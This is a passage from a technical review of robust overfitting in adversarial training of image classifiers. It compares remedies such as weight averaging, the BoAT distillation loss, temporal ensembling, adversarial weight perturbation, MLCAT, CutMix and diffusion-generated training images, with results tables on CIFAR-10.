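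On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-28-10 that Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned had a natural accuracy of 88.15% and a robust accuracy of 51.7% under PGD-20. They compare it with a somewhat deeper network trained against PGD throughout, which had accuracies of 87.25% and 45.84%. Early stopping gives a more robust baseline than that network, since the best checkpoint of the WideResNet-34-10 that Wang and colleagues trained with plain PGD reached 56.62% under PGD-20, with a natural accuracy of 86.38%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to give a more accurate but less robust model than early stopping, although the networks differ slightly in depth. On ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255, the fine-tuned model was also less robust than one given full adversarial training, at 43.0% compared with 45.0%. Jeddi and colleagues give no AutoAttack results.

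Fine-tuning saves time, but less than the reported figures suggest. It is reported to take 486 minutes, compared with 5,418 for full adversarial training, but the first figure appears to leave out the initial training on unaltered images. That stage took 780 minutes for the deeper network, and including it would make the whole procedure about four times as fast as adversarial training instead of eleven. Someone who already has a trained network can skip that stage and get the full saving.

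The one-cycle (or cyclic) schedule also keeps the learning rate low for only a short time. In the 200-epoch version that Rice and colleagues used, the rate is below 0.01 for only the last six epochs of its decline, compared with 100 epochs at 0.01 or less in the standard schedule. Shortening the time at low rates in this way is not enough to prevent overfitting when the loss is cross-entropy. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the one-cycle schedule had a final robust accuracy of 45.19% under AutoAttack. With the standard schedule, the final accuracy was 41.07%, but the best checkpoint had reached 47.88%.

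Liu then replaced cross-entropy with a rescaled squared loss on the output scores:

$$k\,(f_y-M)^2+\sum_{j\neq y} f_j^2$$

Here f<sub>y</sub> is the score of the correct class, f<sub>j</sub> is the score of another class, and k and M are constants. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class increases its lead, so no finite lead minimizes it. The squared loss is lowest when the correct class scores M and the others score zero. With this loss and the one-cycle schedule, the test loss kept falling until the end of training, and final robust accuracy was 48.59%.

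The schedule and the loss appear to work best together. Training with an ordinary squared loss and the standard schedule still dropped 3.70 points between the best and final checkpoints. The rescaled loss could not train from a starting rate of 0.1, which Liu attributes to exploding gradients. The one-cycle schedule avoids this problem by starting from zero. Adding stronger data augmentation raised the final figure to 51.54%, with no drop from the best checkpoint. But because the squared loss limits fitting by itself, these results are not evidence that spending less time at a low rate is enough.

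### Weight decay

The effect of a schedule also depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The usual strength in these experiments is 0.0005. Rice and colleagues found that too small an ℓ2 penalty leaves robust overfitting in place, while too large a penalty prevents fitting. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that adversarial training fails completely with a weight decay of 0.01.

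Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, looked for a better compromise with a WideResNet-28-10 and a cosine schedule. Even the best fixed strength they found, 0.00089, left some robust overfitting. They therefore reset the strength at every update t:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w\|}$$

Adaptive weight decay keeps the pull of the weights towards zero at a fixed fraction of the loss gradient, 2.2% in CIFAR-10 runs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.19% to 50.03%, and natural accuracy from 84.31% to 87.08%.

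With adaptive decay, the weights also ended up five times smaller, with a norm of 7.11 instead of 35.58. Normalisation layers make a network's output largely insensitive to the overall size of its weights, so the same step changes the network more when the weights are small. Adaptive decay may therefore act partly like a higher learning rate, which would fit the imbalance account. Its advantage over a good schedule is less clear, because the baseline is weak. Wang and colleagues' early-stopped WideResNet-34-10 reached 51.94% with fixed weight decay and the standard sharp learning-rate drops, though it is slightly larger and was trained on about 9% more images.

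Work from 2026 on ordinary training also links weight decay to the schedule. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* found that weight decay slows the rise in curvature during training. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* searched for good schedules and found that the best ones lowered the rate later when weight decay was stronger, both on CIFAR-10 and in a language task. Those schedules may not suit adversarial training, because the search ranked them by how well the model fitted its training data. In adversarial training, that ranking could favour the schedules that overfit most, so a useful search would have to rank them by robust accuracy on validation images.

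## Weight averaging and the bootstrapped objective

The small learning-rate drops that prevented robust overfitting worked well only for a weight average, a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of those of the model being trained (the online model). Wang and colleagues found that keeping this copy increased the time per epoch only from 131.6 to 132.1 seconds. But with the standard tenfold drops, the average also overfits, so several methods use the predictions of an average, or of another network, to limit how closely the online model fits its labels.

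### What the average contains

After each update of the online weights θ, the program also updates the average φ:

$$\varphi \leftarrow \gamma\,\varphi+(1-\gamma)\,\theta$$

The online weights from k updates ago therefore make up a share (1 − γ)γ<sup>k</sup> of the average. Wang and colleagues use γ = 0.999, so the newest weights make up 0.1% of the average, and each set's share halves every 693 updates. The effective length of the average is 1/(1 − γ), or about 1,000 updates, which is 2.6 epochs with batches of 128 images. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) uses γ = 0.995, which gives an effective length of about 200 updates, or half an epoch.

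Averaging cancels much of the noise from random batches, which is one reason the average is more robust than the online model. The other usual explanation is that the average lies in a flatter region, where the loss rises more slowly as the weights change, but cancelling noise does not guarantee this. If the loss is quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the centre of a valley is lower than the sides but no flatter. The average is flatter only if the loss curves more sharply at the sides than at the centre. With the loss w⁴, for example, the curvature is 12 at w = −1 and w = 1, but zero at their average.

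Flatness seems to correlate with robustness on new images, a relationship that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) studied in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on true labels and on random ones, then compared how well four measures predicted the robust generalisation gap. Two measures of weight size and one of curvature with respect to the pixels predicted the gap poorly, while flatness with respect to the weights was more reliable.

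The gain from averaging varies across studies and architectures. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, averaging raised the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.38 points for PreActResNet-18 but by only 0.71 for WideResNet-34-10. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found a larger gain for the WideResNet (1.85 points) than for a ResNet-18 (1.12 points).

### Why the average overfits too

Averaging can cancel only the differences between recent copies of the model. If every copy from the last few epochs has memorised the same attacked image of a dog, their average has too. The average also retains little from before the overfitting began. By epoch 200, about 19,000 updates after epoch 150, all the weights from before epoch 150 together make up less than a hundred-millionth of the average. A larger γ would delay the decline but not stop it.

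With the standard schedule, robust accuracy fell slightly more late in training for the weight-averaged model than for the plainly trained one, though the averaged model still finished 1.52 points ahead. The averaged model remains good only while the online model does, so small learning-rate drops suit it well.

### Learning from another network's predictions

In the methods so far, the average has no effect on training. The online weights determine the average, but the online model still learns from one-hot labels, which put all the probability on one class. Knowledge distillation instead trains one network, the student, to match the probabilities that another network, the teacher, gives to every class. If the teacher gives an image 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", those are the student's targets, so training doesn't reward raising "dog" to 0.99.

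Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distillation with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the checkpoints it collects with equal weight. Their method, KD+SWA, requires two teachers trained beforehand, one with adversarial training and one with ordinary training. They report gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points in natural accuracy across five datasets and several kinds of training.

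Wang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with KD+SWA and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 49.82% at the best checkpoint and 49.37% at the last. The peak is no higher than with averaging alone, so the method's main effect was to prevent the drop in robust accuracy late in training. Training the two teachers and then the student took 289.8 seconds per epoch in total, 2.2 times as long as plain adversarial training.

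The case for having a robust model learn from an ordinary one is less clear. Wu and colleagues argue against it because the two behave differently. In their measurements, an ordinary network was confident on both unaltered and attacked images, while a robust network was much less confident on either and changed its predictions less under attack. Copying the ordinary network's confidence could therefore do harm, but the harm can be small. When Wang and colleagues added an ordinary teacher to their full method with a weight of 0.4, final natural accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

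### Temporal ensembling and one-hot labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the model memorising one-hot labels. Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that no model should be confident about every attacked version of them, but one-hot labels train the model to be fully confident. They argue that the model memorises these labels late in training, which makes it less robust on new images.

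They support this with two observations. The first is that robust overfitting did not occur at small attack radii, where one-hot labels should be more suitable. The second is that two networks trained from different random starting weights largely agreed on which training images were hard. When the images were ranked by their loss under attack, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, which means the networks agreed on which of two images was harder more than 92% of the time. So an image's difficulty depends largely on the image and not on the training run. But a hard image can have a good label, and the imbalance account also predicts little overfitting at small radii.

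Dong, Xu and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by training on random labels. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES fitted nearly 100% of the attacked training images even when all the labels were random, so it had enough capacity. The same network trained with plain PGD failed to fit them, and changing the architecture, the optimiser or the attack did not help. They trace this failure to the gradient, which can change abruptly between updates because the attack changes with the weights. Training succeeded when they added the loss on unaltered images at the start and then phased it out. A network with enough capacity can therefore still fail to fit its training data, even when the learning rate is unchanged.

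Their remedy, temporal ensembling, averages predictions instead of weights. For each training image x<sub>i</sub>, the program stores a running average of the model's predictions on the unaltered image and updates it once per epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\,p_i+(1-\eta)\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

It then adds a penalty to the loss on the attacked image x′<sub>i</sub>:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'_i),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f_\theta(x'_i)-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

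Here p̂<sub>i</sub> is the stored average, rescaled to sum to 1. With η = 0.9, it covers roughly the last ten epochs. The weight w rises gradually to 30, and *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) describes the penalty as taking effect close to the first learning-rate drop. The penalty then raises the loss if the model becomes sure about an image it was unsure about before the drop. The method stores ten numbers for each CIFAR-10 image and doesn't need a second network.

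Dong, Xu and colleagues compared it with other remedies on a ResNet-18. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the best checkpoint chosen on the test set.

| Method | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 |
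| KD+SWA | 50.42 | 49.83 | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

Label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability from the correct class to the others for every image, left most of the overfitting in place. This suggests that overconfidence is not the only reason one-hot labels are harmful. Methods that soften the labels by different amounts for different images did much better. Co-teaching trains two networks together, each on only the images that the other selects as likely to have good labels. It also reduced overfitting, but it discards training data. Temporal ensembling had the highest peak, though KD+SWA and self-adaptive training finished slightly ahead of it.

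This pattern fits the label-noise explanation better than a general objection to one-hot labels. Dong, Liu and Shang showed that a model's own predictions, suitably rescaled and mixed with the original labels, can reduce the label noise that attacks create. They chose the scaling and the mixing ratio automatically, with a method similar to those used to make a model's confidence match its accuracy.

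### The bootstrapped objective

KD+SWA requires finished teachers, while temporal ensembling relies on predictions that are several epochs old. Wang and colleagues avoid both by using the current weight average as the teacher. They call the result the Bootstrapped Adversarial Training (BoAT) loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{BoAT}}(x,y;\theta)=\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\varphi(x)\big)$$

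Here x is an attacked image, which the attacker finds using the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the online model. Both networks classify it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum, over classes c, of p<sub>c</sub> ln(p<sub>c</sub>/q<sub>c</sub>), where p is the online model's prediction and q is the averaged model's. It is zero when the two predictions are the same. The trainer optimizes only θ, and the averaging rule updates φ.

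Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the average predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With λ = 1, two possible online predictions have these losses:

| Online prediction | Cross-entropy | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.357 | 0.085 | 0.442 |
| (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.051 | 0.495 | 0.546 |

Cross-entropy alone favours the second prediction by a wide margin, but the extra term makes its confidence too expensive. To find the best prediction, let a be the probability that the online model gives the correct class and q the probability that the average gives it. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

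$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{1}{\lambda a}$$

For q = 0.5, the solution is a = 0.78 with λ = 1, 0.55 with λ = 10, and 0.51 with λ = 60, so a large λ keeps the online model close to its average.

Once the online model reaches 0.78, however, the average drifts towards that value, and the best online prediction rises again. The term therefore slows the growth of confidence without capping it. For a rough estimate, we can assume that the trainer always reaches the best prediction immediately and that the average's predictions catch up at the same rate as its weights. Starting from q = 0.5, confidence would then reach 0.99 after about 12 epochs with λ = 1, but only about 0.64 after 50 epochs with λ = 60. Real training is slower because the trainer must fit many images with one set of weights, but the estimate suggests why a small λ might do little against strong overfitting.

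Wang and colleagues expect the online model and its average to improve each other. The flatter average gives the online model softer targets, so the online model overfits less. The average then consists of better models and provides better targets. In their experiment, both overfit less than with plain cross-entropy and ended in flatter regions. But some of the measured flatness may only reflect lower confidence, because the same proportional change in a network's output scores usually changes its loss less when the scores are smaller.

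The same loop could also make things worse. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* used earlier checkpoints of the same kind of model as teachers. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in the student, while the last one, which had overfitted, increased it. So the averaged model has to be a good teacher when the term takes effect. Wang and colleagues switch the term on at epoch 105, five epochs after the learning rate first drops, and it must then be strong enough to keep the averaged model from deteriorating.

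### The effect of the loss on its own

Wang and colleagues also tested the BoAT loss with the standard decay factor of 10, to separate its effect from that of their small learning-rate drops. They set λ to 10 after the first drop and 60 after the second. The table compares the result with the other methods they ran on PreActResNet-18 with the same schedule. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

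| Method | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Final natural accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.51 | 42.31 | 84.67 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 84.94 |
| KD+SWA | 49.82 | 49.37 | 84.48 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12 | 49.09 | 82.59 |
| Weight averaging with the BoAT loss | 50.56 | 48.98 | 82.42 |

The BoAT loss raised the weight-averaged model's final robust accuracy by 5.15 points and cut its drop from peak to final accuracy from 6.06 points to 1.58. The peak rose by only 0.67 points, and final natural accuracy fell by 2.5. This is good evidence that the loss suppresses robust overfitting even without a gentler schedule. The results don't suggest that it is better than the older methods, since KD+SWA had slightly higher final robust accuracy and about 2 points higher natural accuracy. Its advantage over KD+SWA is shorter training time.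 The full method of Wang and colleagues, which uses the BoAT loss, took 136.2 seconds per epoch, only 3.5% more than plain training.

The best λ depends on how far the learning rate drops. With a decay factor of 4, λ = 1 raised final robust accuracy by 0.93 points and λ = 4 raised it by 2.07. With a factor of 1.5, λ = 1 raised it by 0.64 points, but λ = 4 slightly lowered it. With a factor of 1.3, λ = 4 lowered robust accuracy by 0.45 points and natural accuracy by 2.9. The penalty and a smaller learning-rate drop therefore seem to limit fitting in much the same way. When a small drop has already limited fitting, a strong penalty mainly prevents the model from learning things it should.

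The loss also helps when the learning rate falls gradually. It raised the weight-averaged model's final robust accuracy by 5.73 points, to 49.81%, with a cosine schedule and by 5.00 points, to 49.63%, with a linear one. Wang and colleagues increased λ from zero as the learning rate fell in these runs.

### When the average is wrong

In this kind of self-teaching, the online model may learn its average's mistakes. Suppose the average assigns probability 0.05 to the correct class and 0.90 to a wrong one. With λ = 1, the BoAT loss is lowest when the online model assigns 0.40 to the correct class and 0.57 to the wrong one, which is still a misclassification. With λ = 10, the correct class gets only 0.11. The cross-entropy term still pushes the online model towards the correct class, and the average can improve as the online model does, but a large λ makes recovery slow.

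On the imbalance account, the averaged model's mistakes may be partly an advantage. If the attacker has added cat patterns to a picture of a dog, forcing the model to answer "dog" would teach it the false mapping, and the averaged model's mistake weakens that pressure. The mistake does harm when the model could have learned to recognise the dog from robust features with more training. The BoAT loss treats both cases the same way, which may be why a strong penalty lowers natural accuracy.

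*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* offers a way to judge when a teacher's predictions should be uncertain. For each architecture, its experiments used 60 models, from six training methods with ten random starts each, and identified the training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust checkpoints. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks could classify many of the images that smaller ones could not, so bad labels alone cannot explain why most of these images were misclassified. The paper calls them robustly unlearnable for the smaller network.

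A strong teacher can be confident about such an image because it uses a feature that the student cannot represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorising noise in that image. In a simplified two-class model where the student cannot use one of two robust features, the paper proves that training with a confident teacher gives a robust test error of at least about 50%. The error goes to zero when the teacher is completely unsure about the unlearnable images.

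Results on CIFAR-10 agree with this. The paper measured each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy on unlearnable images, which is zero for a fully confident prediction and 2.30 for equal probabilities over ten classes. Using five distillation methods, it compared two robust teachers:

| Teacher's entropy | Student's final robust accuracy (%) | Late fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 40.68 | 7.23 |
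| 1.882 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

These are averages over the five methods, and final accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Across a wider set of public models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

A weight average has the advantage of sharing the online model's architecture, so it is unlikely to be confident for reasons that the online model cannot represent, at least until both start to memorise. This would also explain why a best checkpoint makes a good teacher and an overfitted one does not. But the theorem concerns teachers that are unsure about unlearnable images, so it does not cover an average that confidently gives the wrong answer.

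Other methods correct the teacher's mistakes directly. *Soften to Defend* (2024) first refines the hard labels and then mixes in knowledge from self-distilled models. Wu and colleagues use a weight average but make sure that the correct class always has the highest probability in the training target. If P<sub>i</sub> is the average's softened prediction for an unaltered image, the target is

$$\lambda_i P_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,y_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda-(P_i^{\text{top}}-P_i^{\text{true}})\big)$$

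where y<sub>i</sub> is the one-hot label, and the bracket subtracts the probability of the correct class from the highest probability of any class. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training, so the target relies more on the average as it improves. Over the same period, the program softens the average's predictions less and less.

With λ = 0.9, a softened prediction of 0.3 for the correct class and 0.5 for a wrong one becomes a target of 0.51 and 0.35. If the prediction is 0.05 and 0.90 instead, the target gives the correct class 0.95. The target is guaranteed to favor the correct class, but this restores nearly full confidence on the images that the averaged model gets most badly wrong. Both the imbalance account and the analysis of unlearnable images suggest that confident labels are most likely to do harm on those images.

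The results are mixed. On a ResNet-18, the new labels raised the best robust accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% and the final robust accuracy from 43.19% to 47.18%, but accuracy still fell 3.20 points from its best to the end of training. Part of this gain overlaps with the gain from weight averaging. When Wu and colleagues evaluated the weight-averaged model, its best robust accuracy was 49.93% with one-hot labels and 50.85% with the new ones. On a WideResNet-34-10, the new labels added only 0.13 points to the averaged model's robust accuracy, though Wu and colleagues had not retuned the method for the larger network.

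## Weight perturbation, data and model size

The bootstrapped objective limits fitting by softening the targets. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) keeps the ordinary labels but trains the network to fit them with slightly perturbed weights. Adding data instead gives the network more to fit. With enough extra images, robust overfitting disappears, and longer training and larger networks help.

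### Attacking the weights as well as the images

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, add a second attack to adversarial training, this time on the weights. If ρ(w) is the average loss on attacked training images at weights w, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\rho(w+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each update has four steps:

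1. PGD alters the images in the batch as usual.
2. The program computes the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights and shifts each layer along it, which raises the loss. The shift v is a fixed fraction γ of the size of the layer's weights, usually 0.5% or 1%.
3. It computes a new gradient at the shifted weights, using the same altered images.
4. It removes the shift and applies the new gradient to the original weights:

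$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\rho(w+v)$$

The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights because their absolute size means little. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. A single gradient step is enough to find the weight perturbation, since five or ten steps gave almost the same robustness. The single-step version adds only about 8% to the training time.

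### Why the shift limits fitting

AWP minimises the loss at the shifted weights, which equals the loss at the original weights plus the rise between the two points, so it penalises steep surroundings. Suppose one valley has a minimum loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 40, and another has a minimum of 0.15 and a curvature of 4. Ordinary training favours the first. A shift of 0.1 from each minimum adds half the curvature times 0.1², which raises the loss to 0.30 in the first valley and 0.17 in the second, so AWP favours the second.

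A steep valley is also harder to settle in. Even when a weight is almost at the bottom, AWP computes the gradient some way up the side, so the update jumps past the bottom and the next one jumps back. For a loss of ½λw² and a shift of fixed size r, gradient descent without momentum ends up alternating between two points at a distance of

$$\frac{\eta\lambda r}{2-\eta\lambda}$$

from the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a shift of 0.1, that is 0.025 for a curvature of 40 and 0.002 for a curvature of 4. If memorising attacked images requires sharply curved regions, as Xu and Zhang argue, AWP should hinder it much as a higher learning rate does, though their analysis suggests that it may penalise curvature more than necessary.

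Wu, Xia and Wang also justify AWP with a PAC-Bayesian bound on the test loss, which depends partly on how much random changes to the weights raise the training loss. The bound is better read as motivation than as a guarantee, because with 50,000 images and 11 million weights, its remaining term stays small only if the random changes are many times larger than the weights. AWP changes the weights by only about 1%.

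Their measurements are more persuasive. Earlier researchers had failed to link flatness to the robust generalisation gap, apparently because they attacked the images once and reused the results at every set of shifted weights, where those attacks no longer worked well. When Wu, Xia and Wang attacked the images afresh at each point, the loss surface was steeper where the gap was wider, both during training and across training methods. Flatness alone is not enough for high robust test accuracy. The early-stopped model had the flattest surface but not the highest accuracy, because it had fitted its training images less well.

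### A smaller fall and a slightly higher peak

The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 for PreActResNet-18.

| Dataset | Plain, best (%) | Plain, final (%) | AWP, best (%) | AWP, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP added 10.3 points of robust accuracy at the end of training but 2.6 at the peak. It almost eliminated robust overfitting on the two CIFAR datasets, but on SVHN robust accuracy still fell by more than 3 points after its peak. Under AutoAttack, AWP improved the best checkpoint of a WideResNet-34-10 from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. The gain was smallest, at 0.52 points, for a method that already used extra unlabelled images, and that method's natural accuracy fell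 by 1.4 points. We'd expect this small gain if AWP and extra data both work mainly by preventing memorisation.

Large weight shifts can lower robust accuracy. At γ = 0.02, the loss surface was flattest and the generalisation gap narrowest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that large shifts considerably lower the best robust accuracy. It explains that a network must use capacity to resist changes to its weights, which leaves less for resisting changes to the images. The paper attributes most of AWP's benefit to suppressing robust overfitting.

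The direction of the shift matters too. Random shifts barely flattened the loss surface until they reached 60% of the size of the weights, and they had to be as large as the weights to flatten it as much as AWP did with shifts of 0.5%. Random shifts that large made the network hard to train, and its test robustness fell.

### MLCAT and the images with small losses

Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) raises the loss only on images that the model already fits well, whereas AWP raises it on the whole batch. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, arrived at this idea by comparing training at different radii. Robust overfitting occurred only at the larger radii, where the losses on attacked training images were spread between small and large. At small radii, most of these losses were small.

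Either the large-loss or the small-loss images could have caused robust overfitting. The large-loss images were mostly missing from the runs that did not overfit, and a supposedly strong attack had achieved little on the small-loss images. To test this, Yu, Han and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 at 8/255 without one group or the other. Robust overfitting was still clear when they removed large-loss images at epoch 100, but it disappeared when they removed small-loss images from the start. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped.

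This timing matches the imbalance account well, since these are the images the trainer could not fit before the drop. Yu, Han and colleagues instead suggest that as the model becomes more robust, the attack on these images becomes too weak, and training on them does harm. But removing small-loss images also limits how closely the model can fit any image, as in the later experiment by Yu, Shi and colleagues, so the images themselves need not be harmful.

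MLCAT keeps the small-loss images, because robust training benefits from more data, and tries to hold their loss above a minimum of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. At a loss of 4.0, the model gives the correct class a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. Nearly every CIFAR-100 image that the model has begun to learn therefore counts as a small-loss image.

The first version, loss scaling, multiplies each small loss ℓ by a factor that brings it up to the minimum:

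$$\frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell}\cdot\ell=\ell_{\min}$$

The program treats the scaling factor as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient is multiplied by that factor. With cross-entropy and no scaling, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. At p = 0.99, scaling raises this magnitude from 0.01 to 1.49. Training therefore keeps taking large steps for images the model has nearly fitted, which Yu, Han and colleagues compare to a higher learning rate for those images alone.

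With loss scaling, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose to 56.90% and did not fall late in training. Under AutoAttack, it was only 28.12%, compared with 47.99% for plain training. Yu, Han and colleagues attribute the low AutoAttack accuracy to the model's sensitivity to attacks that rescale its output scores. They offer loss scaling only as a test of their diagnosis, and the test is weak because the model had little robustness to lose.

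The second version uses weight perturbation. It computes the weight shift from the small-loss images only, then calculates their loss with the shifted weights and the loss on all other images with the original weights. This raises the total loss of the small-loss group but does not guarantee that each image reaches the minimum. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Plain, best (%) | Plain, final (%) | MLCAT, best (%) | MLCAT, final (%) |
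|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 47.99 | 42.08 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 52.13 | 46.09 | 54.65 | 54.56 |

These are real gains, but it is unclear how much of them comes from selecting the small-loss images. In experiments by Wu, Xia and Wang, AWP, which shifts the weights for every image, reached 54.04% on the larger network, starting from a slightly different baseline.

In their ablations, Yu, Han and colleagues varied the minimum loss from 0 to 3. Higher values steadily reduced the fall in robust accuracy late in training, but values above 1.5 lowered robust accuracy overall and sometimes made training collapse. When they instead lowered the loss of small-loss images further, robustness got worse and overfitting remained.

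A separate check in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* confirms that the method limits fitting. For a ResNet-18 trained with the weight-perturbation version, the average probability of the correct class on training data was still only about 0.4 at epoch 200, and only 20% of training images had a loss below 0.5. Adding temporal ensembling, which also discourages confidence, did not improve robust accuracy further, so the two methods seem to have the same effect.

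### Augmentation that makes memorising harder

Data augmentation limits fitting by varying the training images. In the standard experiment, the network trains on each photograph hundreds of times with only small shifts and mirror flips, so it can learn the right answer along with the patterns the attacker usually adds. CutMix replaces a random rectangle in each image with part of another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. The attacker then perturbs a different image each time, so a response memorised for one version is less useful for the next.

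Rebuffi and colleagues found that even the usual random padding and cropping raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 42.27% with no augmentation to 53.66%. They measured robustness with a mixture of AutoAttack and another strong attack at 8/255, and chose checkpoints using validation images.

CutMix prevented the late fall in robust accuracy but did not raise the peak by itself, which matches what Rice and colleagues found for cutout and mixup. The improvement came from combining CutMix with weight averaging. As long as robust accuracy holds steady after the learning rate drops, the average can combine many equally good versions of the model that make different mistakes. On the 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots from one run made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Longer averages were always better with CutMix, but with padding and cropping alone,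 lengthening the average beyond about 130 updates lowered robustness because it then included versions that had already overfitted.

The gain depends on the size of the network. All the models in this table use weight averaging.

| Network | Change in natural accuracy with CutMix (points) | Change in robust accuracy (points) | Robust accuracy with CutMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −2.55 | +1.76 | 52.28 |
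| ResNet-34 | −1.33 | +2.28 | 54.80 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | +1.77 | +3.06 | 57.50 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | +1.23 | +2.90 | 60.07 |

The two smaller networks became more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, which suggests they could not fit the harder data well enough. The larger networks improved on both measures. Wang and colleagues use a larger decay factor with CutMix for the same reason.

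Some kinds of augmentation cause underfitting more easily than others. Mixup worked best when the blended images stayed close to the originals, while cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys the fine detail that robust classification needs, while a patch leaves the detail around it intact.

### Generated images

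A generative model can supply images that the classifier has never seen. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. For CIFAR-10, they took an existing model trained only on that dataset and used it to generate images of a given class, so each image came with a label. In most of their experiments, each epoch still contained 50,000 images, 30% original and 70% generated, so training took no longer than with the original images alone.

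The table gives results for a WideResNet-28-10 after 400 epochs, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. The size of the generated set and the mixing ratio determine the values in the second column.

| Generated images | Times the model sees each one | Best (%) | Final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
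| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 | None |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 | None |
| 50 million | Under 1 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

As the generated set grew, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. The extra images therefore limited fitting, as the other remedies do, but they raised the peak by about 10 points, while AWP or MLCAT raised it by 2 or 3. This is probably because the model also learns something useful from new images, whereas the other remedies only keep it from learning the wrong things.

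Robust accuracy depends on the quality of the generated images as well as their number. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With a million generated images, reducing the FID from 35.54 to 1.82 raised robust accuracy from 57.78% to 63.35%, though even the poorer images gave better results than using none.

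Once a million generated images were available, CutMix no longer helped. Robust accuracy was 62.81% with CutMix and 63.35% with ordinary cropping and flipping, and none of the other four augmentations tested did better than cropping and flipping either. If augmentation works by making a small dataset harder to memorise, it should help little when the dataset is large.

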